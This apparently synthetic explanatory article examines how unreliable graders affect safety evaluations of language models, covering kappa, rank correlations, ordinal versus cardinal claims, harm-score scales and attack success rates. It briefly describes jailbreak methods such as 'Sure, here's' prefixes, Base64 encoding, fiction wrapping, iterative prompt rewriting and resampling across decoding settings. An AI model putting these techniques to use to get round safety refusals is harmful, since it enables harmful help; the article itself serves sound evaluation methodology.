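# When safety evaluations with unreliable graders can still support rank-order conclusions

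## Graders, rates and rankings in safety evaluation

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how readily the model helps with harmful requests. Evaluators send the model a set of such requests, and a *grader*, which can be a person or a program, decides whether each response contains harmful help. The model's score is the share of responses judged harmful. Researchers and developers use these scores to rank models and attack methods, and to check whether a new defense works. All of these comparisons depend on the graders' verdicts, and graders often disagree. Here, *system* means whatever the evaluation ranks, which can be a model, an attack, or a model together with a defense.

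Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, ran a typical safety evaluation using HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, copyright, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm. Mazeika and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, had released the set with results for 18 attack methods and 33 models, so that different teams could compare attacks and defenses in a standard way. Zhang collected one response to each request from each of six models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4-6 then labeled every response harmful or not harmful and gave a short reason. Zhang dropped the few labels in an unreadable format and calculated the percentage of each model's responses that were labeled harmful. Under one version of the grading instructions, this was 15.3% for DeepSeek V3 and 2.6% for MiniMax M2, with the other four models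 in between. Ranking the models by this percentage puts MiniMax M2 as the safest of the six.

Testing a jailbreak, an attack that tries to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, adds one more step. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a transformation of an original request. The attacker might add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or encode the request in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model answers the transformed request, but the grader judges the answer against the original one.

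### People, classifiers and language models as graders

Human graders usually set the standard for automatic ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) had people score responses from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance without reservations. A 3 meant partial help with significant caveats, and any score of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Hired labelers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. Schwinn and colleagues rechecked 90 assignments and agreed with the labelers on harmful or harmless in 95% of cases. But human grading is too slow and expensive to cover every response to an attack like one in the study, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

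One kind of automatic grader is a trained classifier, a model trained only to sort text, in this case into harmful and harmless. HarmBench comes with one, and LlamaGuard-3 is another. An even cruder kind is a program that searches the response for fixed phrases.

The de facto standard grader, according to Schwinn and colleagues, is a general-purpose language model that receives the response and written grading instructions. Such a grader is a model plus a prompt (the text someone gives a model to work from), so changing either one makes a different grader. Zhang wrote twelve prompts for the same grader model. Half had it split each response into separate claims and check each one, while the other half had it make one overall judgment. Half of the twelve cast the model as an experienced safety expert. All twelve used the same definition of harm, but changing the prompt alone moved one tested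 model's measured rate by as much as 24.2 percentage points.

### Two rates

A *harmful-response rate* is the share of a model's responses that a grader calls harmful. Anthropic reports the complement, a harmless response rate, for its Claude models. An *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a grader judges that an attack obtained a harmful answer.

The two counts are equal when each request gets one response, but they can differ when the attacker may try repeatedly. Suppose an attack makes 100 attempts at each of ten requests, and on five of those requests exactly one attempt produces a harmful answer. The ASR is 50%, but only 5 of the 1,000 responses, or 0.5%, are harmful. Both definitions include a grader, so a rate is incomplete unless the grader is named.

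### Agreement between graders

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of responses on which two graders give the same verdict. It has a well-known weakness when one verdict is much more common than the other. In the invented example below, two graders each judged the same 100 responses.

| | Grader B: harmful | Grader B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
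| **Grader A: harmful** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Grader A: not harmful** | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The graders agree on 8 + 78 = 86 responses, which sounds good. But most responses are harmless in the eyes of both, and two graders who handed out verdicts at random, keeping only their own overall rates, would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

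$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.86, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Grader A calls 10% of responses harmful and grader B 20%, so by chance both would say "harmful" with probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 and both "not harmful" with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. That makes $p_e$ = 0.74, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.26, or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

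The table doesn't show which system wrote each response. The twelve responses that only grader B called harmful might be spread evenly across the systems or all come from one. Kappa is the same in either case, but the disagreement is much more likely to affect the ranking if all twelve come from one system.

### Agreement between rankings

A rank correlation compares the orders directly. As an example from Zhang's results, the table gives the harmful-response rates of four of the six models under two of the twelve prompts. Both prompts assign the grader the role of an expert, but one calls for a claim-by-claim check and the other for an overall judgment. Rank 1 is the safest.

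| System | Claim-by-claim prompt | Rank | Overall-judgment prompt | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 1 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 5.8% | 2 | 16.8% | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 3 | 15.0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 4 | 29.0% | 4 |

Kendall's tau works on pairs. Four systems form six pairs, and for each pair one asks whether the two graders put the same system ahead. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ in opposite orders, and $n$ systems without ties,

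$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Only Sonnet and GLM-5 change places, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the differences in rank instead. If $d$ is the difference between a system's two ranks, then, again without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Two systems move by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Both measures run from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for identical orders. Tau is easier to interpret because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that the two graders order the same way, which here is five out of six. Neither number is strong evidence with only four systems, because tau can take only seven values and a single swap between neighbors lowers it from 1 to 0.67.

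Both coefficients also ignore distance. Sonnet and GLM-5 are about two percentage points apart under either prompt, which comes to seven or eight responses out of 400, so it is not very surprising that they trade places. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2 stay at opposite ends, even though the first one's rate nearly doubles with the change of prompt and the other's falls. (Sonnet, incidentally, is being ranked by itself, since it is also the grader model.)

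### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a grader has a reliability problem if another grader would have given a different result, and a validity problem if the result is wrong.

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe reliability as the consistency of scores over repetitions of a measurement procedure. They add that there is no universally correct definition of a repetition. The investigator has to decide what may change between repetitions, based on the intended use of the scores. In a safety evaluation, the person grading, the wording of the grading prompt, or the set of requests might change. The same evaluation can therefore be unreliable as a measure of rates and quite reliable as a measure of order.

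Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates the difference between reliability and validity with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are consistent, and therefore reliable, but not accurate. Such a thermometer would still rank ten cities correctly from coldest to warmest. A thermometer that reads too high only in direct sunlight could rank them incorrectly, even if it repeated its readings perfectly every day. Graders have a similar fault when they make more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's, and checking their consistency will not reveal it.

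Judging whether a grader is valid requires a standard to compare it against. Chouldechova and colleagues call this standard the "oracle", the ideal criterion of success that the grader only approximates. Where a company policy defines harm, an expert's ruling on whether a response violates the policy could serve as the oracle. People can disagree about the criterion. Schwinn and colleagues told their labelers to assess whether the model complied with the request, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would not run. Someone who worries mainly about real-world damage might want broken code counted as harmless, and would then consider a different grader valid.

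Sometimes no single correct verdict exists. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluators usually merge several human ratings into one label per response, then check how often the automatic grader matches it. But whether a remark is toxic may depend on the cultural context, and careful raters can reasonably choose either answer. Forcing them to choose yes or no hides this ambiguity. Zhang's experiment had no human labels, so it can show that two prompts give different results but not which is closer to the truth.

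### Generalizability theory

The reliability problem arose in educational testing long before language models existed. A pupil's score depends on the pupil, but also on which version of the test the school used, on the day, and on who marked it. Classical test theory put all the influences other than the pupil into a single error term. According to *Lee J. Cronbach* (Shavelson, 2009), the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleague Goldine Gleser set out to write a handbook on measurement, but realized that reliability, a supposedly familiar topic, was too poorly understood to build on. Their handbook project turned into generalizability theory. The first article on the theory appeared in 1963 and the standard monograph, by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, in 1972, though most of the monograph's research dates from the 1960s (Brennan and Liao, 2020, *Generalizability Theory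 References*).

Generalizability theory treats an observed score as one of many that would have served the same purpose, such as scores from another examiner or another set of questions. Whoever uses the score would ideally have the average over all these acceptable alternatives. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote the monograph's description of reliability as "a question of accuracy of generalization", which means how well the observed score approximates that average.

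A source of variation in the measurement, such as the examiner or the choice of questions, is a *facet*. Facets are named separately because they can differ enormously in importance and because the remedy for one does nothing for another. Shavelson recounts a study of the American military in which judges watched mechanics, machinists and infantrymen perform a sample of their duties. Disagreement among the judges was negligible, but the choice of tasks mattered a great deal, so it made sense to spend money on more tasks and a single well-trained judge. Shavelson and Webb describe an opposite case, in which two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster and two raters scored the interviews for psychiatric impairment. On the anxiety scale, the interviewers' inconsistency about particular survivors was nearly as large as the differences among the survivors. Such inconsistency disturbs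 the order of the survivors, which would have stayed the same if one interviewer had simply found more anxiety in everybody.

In a safety evaluation, the facets include the graders, their prompts, the harmful requests and the chance variation between runs of a model. The systems take the place of the pupils as the thing to measure. *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a 2026 paper on benchmarks that language models grade, makes this choice explicitly. Earlier applications of the theory to language models measured individual test items, which answers a question about the quality of the labels. The system is the right choice for anyone who wants to know which model is safer or which attack is stronger. The question is then which comparisons between systems still hold if graders disagree and the rates change.

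## Stating the comparison: order, size of difference or absolute rate

Verdicts can show which of two systems is safer while leaving the size of the difference and the absolute rates uncertain. In Zhang's results, MiniMax M2 looked safer than DeepSeek V3 under both the claim-by-claim prompt and the overall-judgment prompt, but the gap was 12.7 percentage points under the first and 28.5 under the second. If a customer had required a rate below 20%, DeepSeek V3 would have passed under the first prompt and failed under the second.

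An *ordinal claim* is about order alone, such as "MiniMax M2 is safer than DeepSeek V3". A *cardinal claim* is about amounts, such as a rate, the size of a gap, or whether a rate meets a threshold.

### Four claims and the grader faults they tolerate

An evaluator might claim that system A is safer than system B, that a set of systems falls in a certain order, that A is safer than B by a certain amount, or that A's harmful-response rate is below a certain threshold. These claims are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but only roughly, since knowing the gap between two systems doesn't settle where the others rank. The table below uses invented numbers to compare the correct harmful-response rates of three systems with the rates that three faulty graders would report.

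| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rate | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Grader 1: five points too high for every system | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| Grader 2: misses half of all harmful responses | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Grader 3: correct on B and C, too strict with A | 25% | 20% | 40% |

The first two graders differ from the correct standard in *severity*, a general tendency to call responses harmful that a grader applies equally to every system. Both put the systems in the right order. Grader 1 also gets the gaps between systems right, but it would wrongly fail system A against a limit of 12%. Grader 2 halves the gap between A and C from 30 points to 15, and it would wrongly pass C against a limit of 25%. Grader 3's error affects only one system, and it reverses the order of A and B.

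Suppose the measured rate is some function $f$ of the correct rate, and $f$ is the same for all systems. The systems keep their order whenever $f$ is increasing. Differences in percentage points stay the same only if $f(x) = x + c$, which shifts every system's rate by the same number of points. A claim that a rate is above or below a threshold requires $f(x) = x$, or at least an error too small to move the rate across the threshold. Generalizability theory similarly uses one reliability coefficient for relative comparisons and another for absolute scores.

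In practice, the rates are unlikely to all shift by the same number of points. A rate of 2% can't fall by five points, and a stricter standard mostly changes the verdicts on borderline responses, which some systems produce more often than others. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked for ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". Compared with a single verdict, this lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points, depending on the attack, the model and the grader. The order of the attacks stayed the same, but some of the gaps between them must have changed because the drops were so different. The test set had only ten requests, so the stable order is modest evidence.

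A full ranking is more likely to be wrong than a single comparison because every pair must be in the right order. Six systems form fifteen pairs, and misordering one close pair makes the whole ranking wrong. It is often better to claim less. With Zhang's four models, for example, an evaluator could report only the safest and the least safe, and leave the order of the middle two undecided.

### Averaging graded harm scores

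Many graders give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, as in the scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) that Schwinn and colleagues used. Ranking systems by their average score treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but the category descriptions give no reason to think these steps are equal.

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sets out this distinction by classifying scales according to how their numbers can be changed without changing what they mean. An ordinal scale permits any relabeling that keeps the order, so 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could just as well be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6. An interval scale has equal steps and permits only a change of unit and zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. In Stevens's scheme, medians and percentiles are suitable for ordinal scales, but means require an interval scale.

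Here are invented scores for ten responses from each of three systems.

| Score | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **Mean** | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| **Mean if the top score is 6** | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

X refuses most requests but complies fully with three. Y rarely refuses outright but never gives more than partial help. X looks safer than Y with the usual labels, but more dangerous if the top category is relabeled as 6. Which is more dangerous depends on how much worse full compliance is than partial help, and using the labels 1 to 5 assumes an answer that no one has thought about. Medians avoid this problem but are a poor guide to safety, since X's median is 1 and would still be 1 if a fourth response were fully compliant.

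System Z has a higher mean than X under both sets of labels. No relabeling can change this, because Z's share of responses that reach each score is at least as large as X's.

| Share scoring | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 or more | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 or more | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | 30% | 0% | 40% |

Z's share is higher than X's in every row. This is *first-order stochastic dominance*, which *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) defines as one variable having the greater probability of exceeding every possible cut point. If the labels are $h_1 < h_2 < \dots < h_5$ and $S(k)$ is the share scoring $k$ or more, the difference between two means is

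$$\bar{h}_Z - \bar{h}_X = \sum_{k=2}^{5} (h_k - h_{k-1})\,[S_Z(k) - S_X(k)]$$

Relabeling changes the step sizes $h_k - h_{k-1}$ but keeps them positive, so if the brackets are all positive, the sum is too. This holds even if some brackets are zero, as long as the rest are positive. The brackets for Y minus X are 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.3. With equal steps the sum is 0.2, but if the first three steps stay equal and the last is more than 5/3 as large as each of them, the sum becomes negative. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) proves the general rule that relabeling can't reverse a difference in means if and only if all the cumulative shares differ in the same direction.

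Economists who study happiness surveys have argued about this for years. In one American survey, people could answer "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". As national income per person rose, both extreme answers became less common. When the answers were scored 1, 2 and 3 from least to most happy, average happiness fell slightly. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". But Kaiser and Vendrik found no set of scores that made the rise statistically significant.

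Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, concluded that the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness are "strong and unlikely to ever be satisfied", and rejected them in nine areas of happiness research. They argue in part that people who give the same answer may still differ in how they feel. Two responses that score 5 can likewise differ in how much they would help an attacker, so even the comparison of X with Z could be wrong if X's fully compliant answers were far more useful than Z's. *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (2025) explains that dominance in the underlying quantity implies dominance in the categories, but not the other way round. Kaiser and Vendrik reply that surveys don't record differences within a category, so a reversal based on those differences is speculative. Safety evaluators, however, can look for such differences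 by reading the responses that scored 5.

People usually defend averages by saying that the steps between ratings are close enough to equal. According to *A Happy Probability* (2024), the useful question is how close the ratings are to cardinal, since small departures may make no practical difference. *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* supports this with real survey ratings. Methods that assume equal steps led to the same conclusions as methods that don't in practically all cases.

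Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026) provides much broader evidence. Their experiments showed that people's use of response scales departs only mildly from equal steps. They then recalculated the results of 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals. If a relabeling only has to preserve the order of the categories, some relabeling reverses about 60% of the results. If it must also be plausible given how people use scales, the figure is about 25%. More precise results were much more robust, and roughly 95% of those significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under any relabeling. Ratios between effects, such as the effect of unemployment relative to that of income, varied substantially even under plausible relabelings, so, as with severity, the direction of a difference was more robust than its size.

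Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of departure from equal steps runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a single step takes up the whole range. The relabeling that reversed X and Y scores 0.2. Adjusting all four steps a little reverses X and Y at about 0.08, when the scale is still nearly linear. So even someone who accepts the defense of averages shouldn't rank X and Y by their means.

These findings come from people answering surveys, and language-model graders may use numbers differently. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, graded identical responses on thirteen numerical scales that differed in width, starting point and boundaries. The average scores still varied with the scale after they were converted to a common range of 0 to 100.

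One way around the problem is to estimate the steps from the data. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, in which the odds of a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ satisfy

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $\delta$ the difficulty of the item, $\alpha$ the grader's severity, and $\tau_k$ the threshold for reaching category $k$. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. (On a harm scale, where a strict grader gives higher numbers, $\alpha$ would have the opposite sign.) The severity term is most useful when different graders score different systems, because without it a system could rank higher just by being assigned a lenient grader. But each grader has only one $\alpha$, so the model assumes that a grader is equally strict with every system.

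### Choosing a cutoff

Many evaluators, including Schwinn and colleagues, avoid averages by converting scores into verdicts. This removes the assumption of equal steps but makes the result depend on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, system Y has a harmful-response rate of 50% and X has 30%. With a cutoff of 4, Y drops to zero and X stays at 30%. Each row of the cumulative shares is the harmful-response rate at one cutoff, so dominance means that the order of the two systems is the same at every cutoff.

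It can be hard to choose the cutoff in advance. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which introduces a jailbreak defense, includes tests with PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt to get past another's refusals. The grader scored cases from 1 to 10, and none reached 10. After reading responses at several levels, the researchers decided that those scoring 9 already contained harmful content and counted them as successes. With a cutoff of 10, the measured ASR would have been zero. The lower cutoff made their own defense look worse, so there is no reason to suspect bias in its favor, but choosing a cutoff after seeing the scores would allow researchers to favor their own method.

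A yes-or-no verdict can also have an average hidden inside it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used the StrongREJECT instructions, under which a grader first decides whether the response is a refusal and then rates its specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero, and any other response scores

$$z = \frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

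Scores above 0.5 counted as successes, so the ratings for specificity and convincingness had to add up to at least 7. A response with ratings of 5 and 2 succeeds, while one with 3 and 3 fails. Using this rule means assuming that a point of specificity makes up for a point of convincingness.

The simplest check is to report the comparison at several cutoffs. When *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) raised its cutoff, both rates it compared fell, but the gap stayed near ten points. With only five categories, it is easy to publish the full distribution and let readers apply their own cutoff.

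### Comparing like with like

Even with a perfect grader, two success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues name two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Measurement validity covers grader error, among other things. *Conceptual coherence* requires the two rates to estimate comparable underlying quantities. In their example, a medical trial lacks coherence because it compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would remain meaningless.

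Their main case is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from 2023. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Its developers reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG. But they sampled 8 responses to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one for the grader. GCG got one response per request, after 500 steps of optimization. So 0.89 is roughly how often at least one of 392 attempts works, while 0.31 is how often a single attempt works.

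If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p$ = 0.01 and $K$ = 392, the chance of at least one success is 0.98. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would succeed on nearly every request without being any better per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the strings it produced along the way.

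Giving two attacks unequal numbers of attempts can change their order as well as the gap between them. For example, if one attack always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, and another works 10% of the time on every request, the first leads by 30% to 10% with one attempt. With ten attempts, the first still succeeds on 30% of requests, while the second succeeds at least once on about 65%. Both orders are valid, because the first applies to an attacker who gets one try and the second to an attacker who gets ten.

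Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. The single-attempt ASR stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, where a model's word choice is most random. But the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, and even when that chance is small, the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts is much larger.

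An attack that gets many attempts per request needs a baseline that gets just as many. One large study of 17 jailbreaks gave each attack about 50 attempts per request but the unmodified requests only one. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests had an attack success rate of 0.31 and the best jailbreak 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request at a high temperature and got 0.83. They used a different grader, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks in the first study had scored below 0.6.

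Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will report a false success on 63% of requests after 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 plain requests 100 times. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases reported success on all 50, while the grader with the StrongREJECT instructions reported success on half. Both had reported none in the single-attempt test.

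Matching the number of attempts can be difficult. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites it. On the model Vicuna, DeepInception got one response per request and scored 32%, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds and scored 64%. When each attack was allowed at most five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. But the limit also cut rewriting from five searches to one, and rewriting uses extra model calls to revise prompts, so equal numbers of responses didn't mean equal effort. The experiment ran only once, on 50 requests. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets where possible.

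Two rates based on the same number of attempts can still combine those attempts differently. If each of two prompt templates works on a different half of the requests, the best single template has an ASR of 50%, but counting a request as a success when either template works gives 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the first figure and others use it for the second. The requests also need to be comparable. A higher ASR for hate speech than for adult content may only mean that the benchmark's adult-content requests were harder to fulfill, unless the requests in both categories reflect what users actually ask.

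### Writing the claim down

These points are best settled before grading starts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously, and that this often can't be fixed later unless the experimenters kept very detailed records. A short form is enough to record these points. It should list the set of graders, because an order that holds under one grading prompt may not hold under another, and the claim should state its intended scope.

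| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Order, size of gap, or threshold | Attack 1 has a higher ASR than attack 2; no claim about how much higher |
| Systems | Exact versions and settings | Both attacks against the same model version at the same temperature |
| Requests | Source and selection rule | All 400 HarmBench requests, for both attacks |
| Attempts allowed | Responses per request, stopping rule, and how attempts combine | Ten responses with no early stopping; one success is enough; plain requests also get ten |
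| Success criterion | Definition and cutoff | Usable help with the original request; 3 or more on a five-point scale, with the order also reported at 2, 4 and 5 |
| Set of graders | The graders for which the claim should hold | Three language models with two prompts each, all scoring the same saved responses |

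## What low agreement between graders does and does not show

Once several graders have scored the same saved responses, an evaluator can measure their agreement with kappa. A low kappa does not necessarily rule out a conclusion about how the systems rank, because kappa describes agreement on single responses, while a ranking depends on each system's average over hundreds of them. In this invented example, three graders score equal numbers of responses from two systems.

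| | System 1 | System 2 | Kappa with grader A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 10% | 12% | |
| Grader B: flags what A flags, plus another 40% of each system's responses | 50% | 52% | 0.21 |
| Grader C: flags what A flags, plus another 4% of system 1's responses | 14% | 12% | 0.91 |

Grader B disagrees with grader A on 40% of the responses, but the order of the systems and the gap between them stay the same because B is stricter with both systems by the same amount. Grader C disagrees with A on only 2% of the responses but reverses the order.

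### How a weak grader can get the order right

Graders also disagree because they make random mistakes, and random mistakes tend to average out. Suppose a grader catches 50% of harmful responses and flags 30% of harmless ones, regardless of which system wrote them. If 400 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the grader's expected verdicts compare with the correct ones as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
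|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| **Harmless** | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| **Total** | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

The grader is right on 620 responses, so the observed agreement is 0.62. Agreement expected by chance is 0.40 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.62 = 0.524, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.62 - 0.524}{1 - 0.524} \approx 0.20$$

Few people would trust a grader that flags 50% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones to judge a single response, but it can still rank two systems correctly in expectation. If the systems' true harmful-response rates are 50% and 30%, then out of 100 responses from the more dangerous system, the grader flags on average 25 of the 50 harmful ones and 15 of the 50 harmless ones, or 40 in all. Out of 100 from the safer system, it flags on average 15 of the 30 harmful ones and 21 of the 70 harmless ones, or 36. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4 because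 replacing a harmless response with a harmful one raises the chance of a flag by only 20 percentage points.

A smaller gap takes more data to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of responses needed from each system is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates that the grader would report on average.

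| Grader | Expected rates | Gap | Responses needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% and 30% | 20 points | about 90 |
| Weak | 40% and 36% | 4 points | about 2,300 |

Dividing the gap by five multiplies the sample by roughly 25. With the 400 requests in HarmBench and one response to each, the weak grader would put the safer system ahead about 88% of the time, but the difference would be statistically significant only about 21% of the time. (The formula treats the two samples as independent. Giving both systems the same requests usually reduces the number needed, though less so when the grader is noisy.)

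All this assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both systems. If it flagged 36% of the safer system's harmless responses instead of 30%, that system's expected flag rate would be 40.2%, just above the other's 40%, and a larger sample would only make the wrong order look more certain. So a weak grader requires far more responses, and a small difference in its error rates between the systems can cancel a large true difference in their safety.

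### Kappa when harm is rare

Kappa also depends on how common harmful responses are. The next table shows this for a much better grader, which flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. Only the share of harmful responses changes from row to row.

| Share of responses that are harmful | Agreement with the truth | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 94.0% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 94.8% | 0.61 |
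| 2% | 94.9% | 0.40 |

The grader is equally good in every row, and on average it preserves 85% of any true gap between systems. Yet as harm becomes rarer, kappa falls by more than half, while percent agreement rises slightly. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is most of the agreement when harm is rare. The same grader will therefore have a lower kappa when the models under test are safer.

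Medical researchers have long known that kappa can be low even when graders agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the example of two examiners who looked for a particular feature in 60 eyes and agreed on 53, or 88%. In 52 of those 53 eyes both saw the feature, and kappa was only 0.18. Rearranging the data so that the examiners agreed on 27 positive and 26 negative cases, with the same seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa against prevalence for pairs of evaluators with fixed accuracy and finds the same pattern. It also considers an alternative coefficient, AC1, which stays close to the observed agreement whatever the prevalence. AC1 would be a better summary of graders' agreement on a very safe model, although, like kappa, it pools the different systems' responses.

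Other reliability coefficients also depend on the choice of responses. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, studied KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a yes-or-no checklist rank a set of responses. In simulations with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the responses differed in quality. On real verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 0.522, and on error-free verdicts for the same responses it was 0.523, so a team using a cutoff of 0.7 would have rejected even a perfect grader.

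### Assessors who disagree about search results

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced the problem of unreliable graders decades ago. They score a search system by whether it puts relevant documents near the top of its results, and human assessors decide which documents are relevant to each query. Assessors often disagree, so critics doubted that the resulting rankings of search systems were meaningful.

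Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested this with data from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two more assessors judged a sample of the documents for each query, so every query had three sets of judgments. Choosing one assessor's judgments for each query gives $3^m$ possible complete sets for $m$ queries. Voorhees ranked the search systems under many of these sets and compared the rankings.

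Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. The assessors' overlap, the number of judgments they shared divided by the total number, was 0.36. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.89, which means that about 95% of the pairs of systems stayed in the same order. A NIST slide gives a higher mean tau, 0.938, and reports similar results for other query sets, performance measures and kinds of assessors.

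Parry and colleagues tested whether this still held for modern test collections, which have short documents, unexplained queries and four grades of relevance. Eight retrieval researchers reassessed documents for 43 queries from a widely used 2019 collection, with two assigned to each query. Many disagreements were about what the searcher wanted. For a query about speech disorders caused by cerebral palsy, one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, while the other imagined someone who already knew the medical terms and only wanted the connection between them.

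Overlap with the original judgments was just 0.15, but tau was 0.897, almost the same as in 2000. Overlap dropped partly because four grades offer more ways to disagree than two. When the grades were merged into relevant and not relevant, overlap was between 0.45 and 0.48, higher than Voorhees's figure. The new experiment therefore shows that rankings stay largely the same despite a lot of disagreement about degrees of relevance, but not that they would if agreement collapsed. Disagreement about degrees matters because the performance measure used all four grades.

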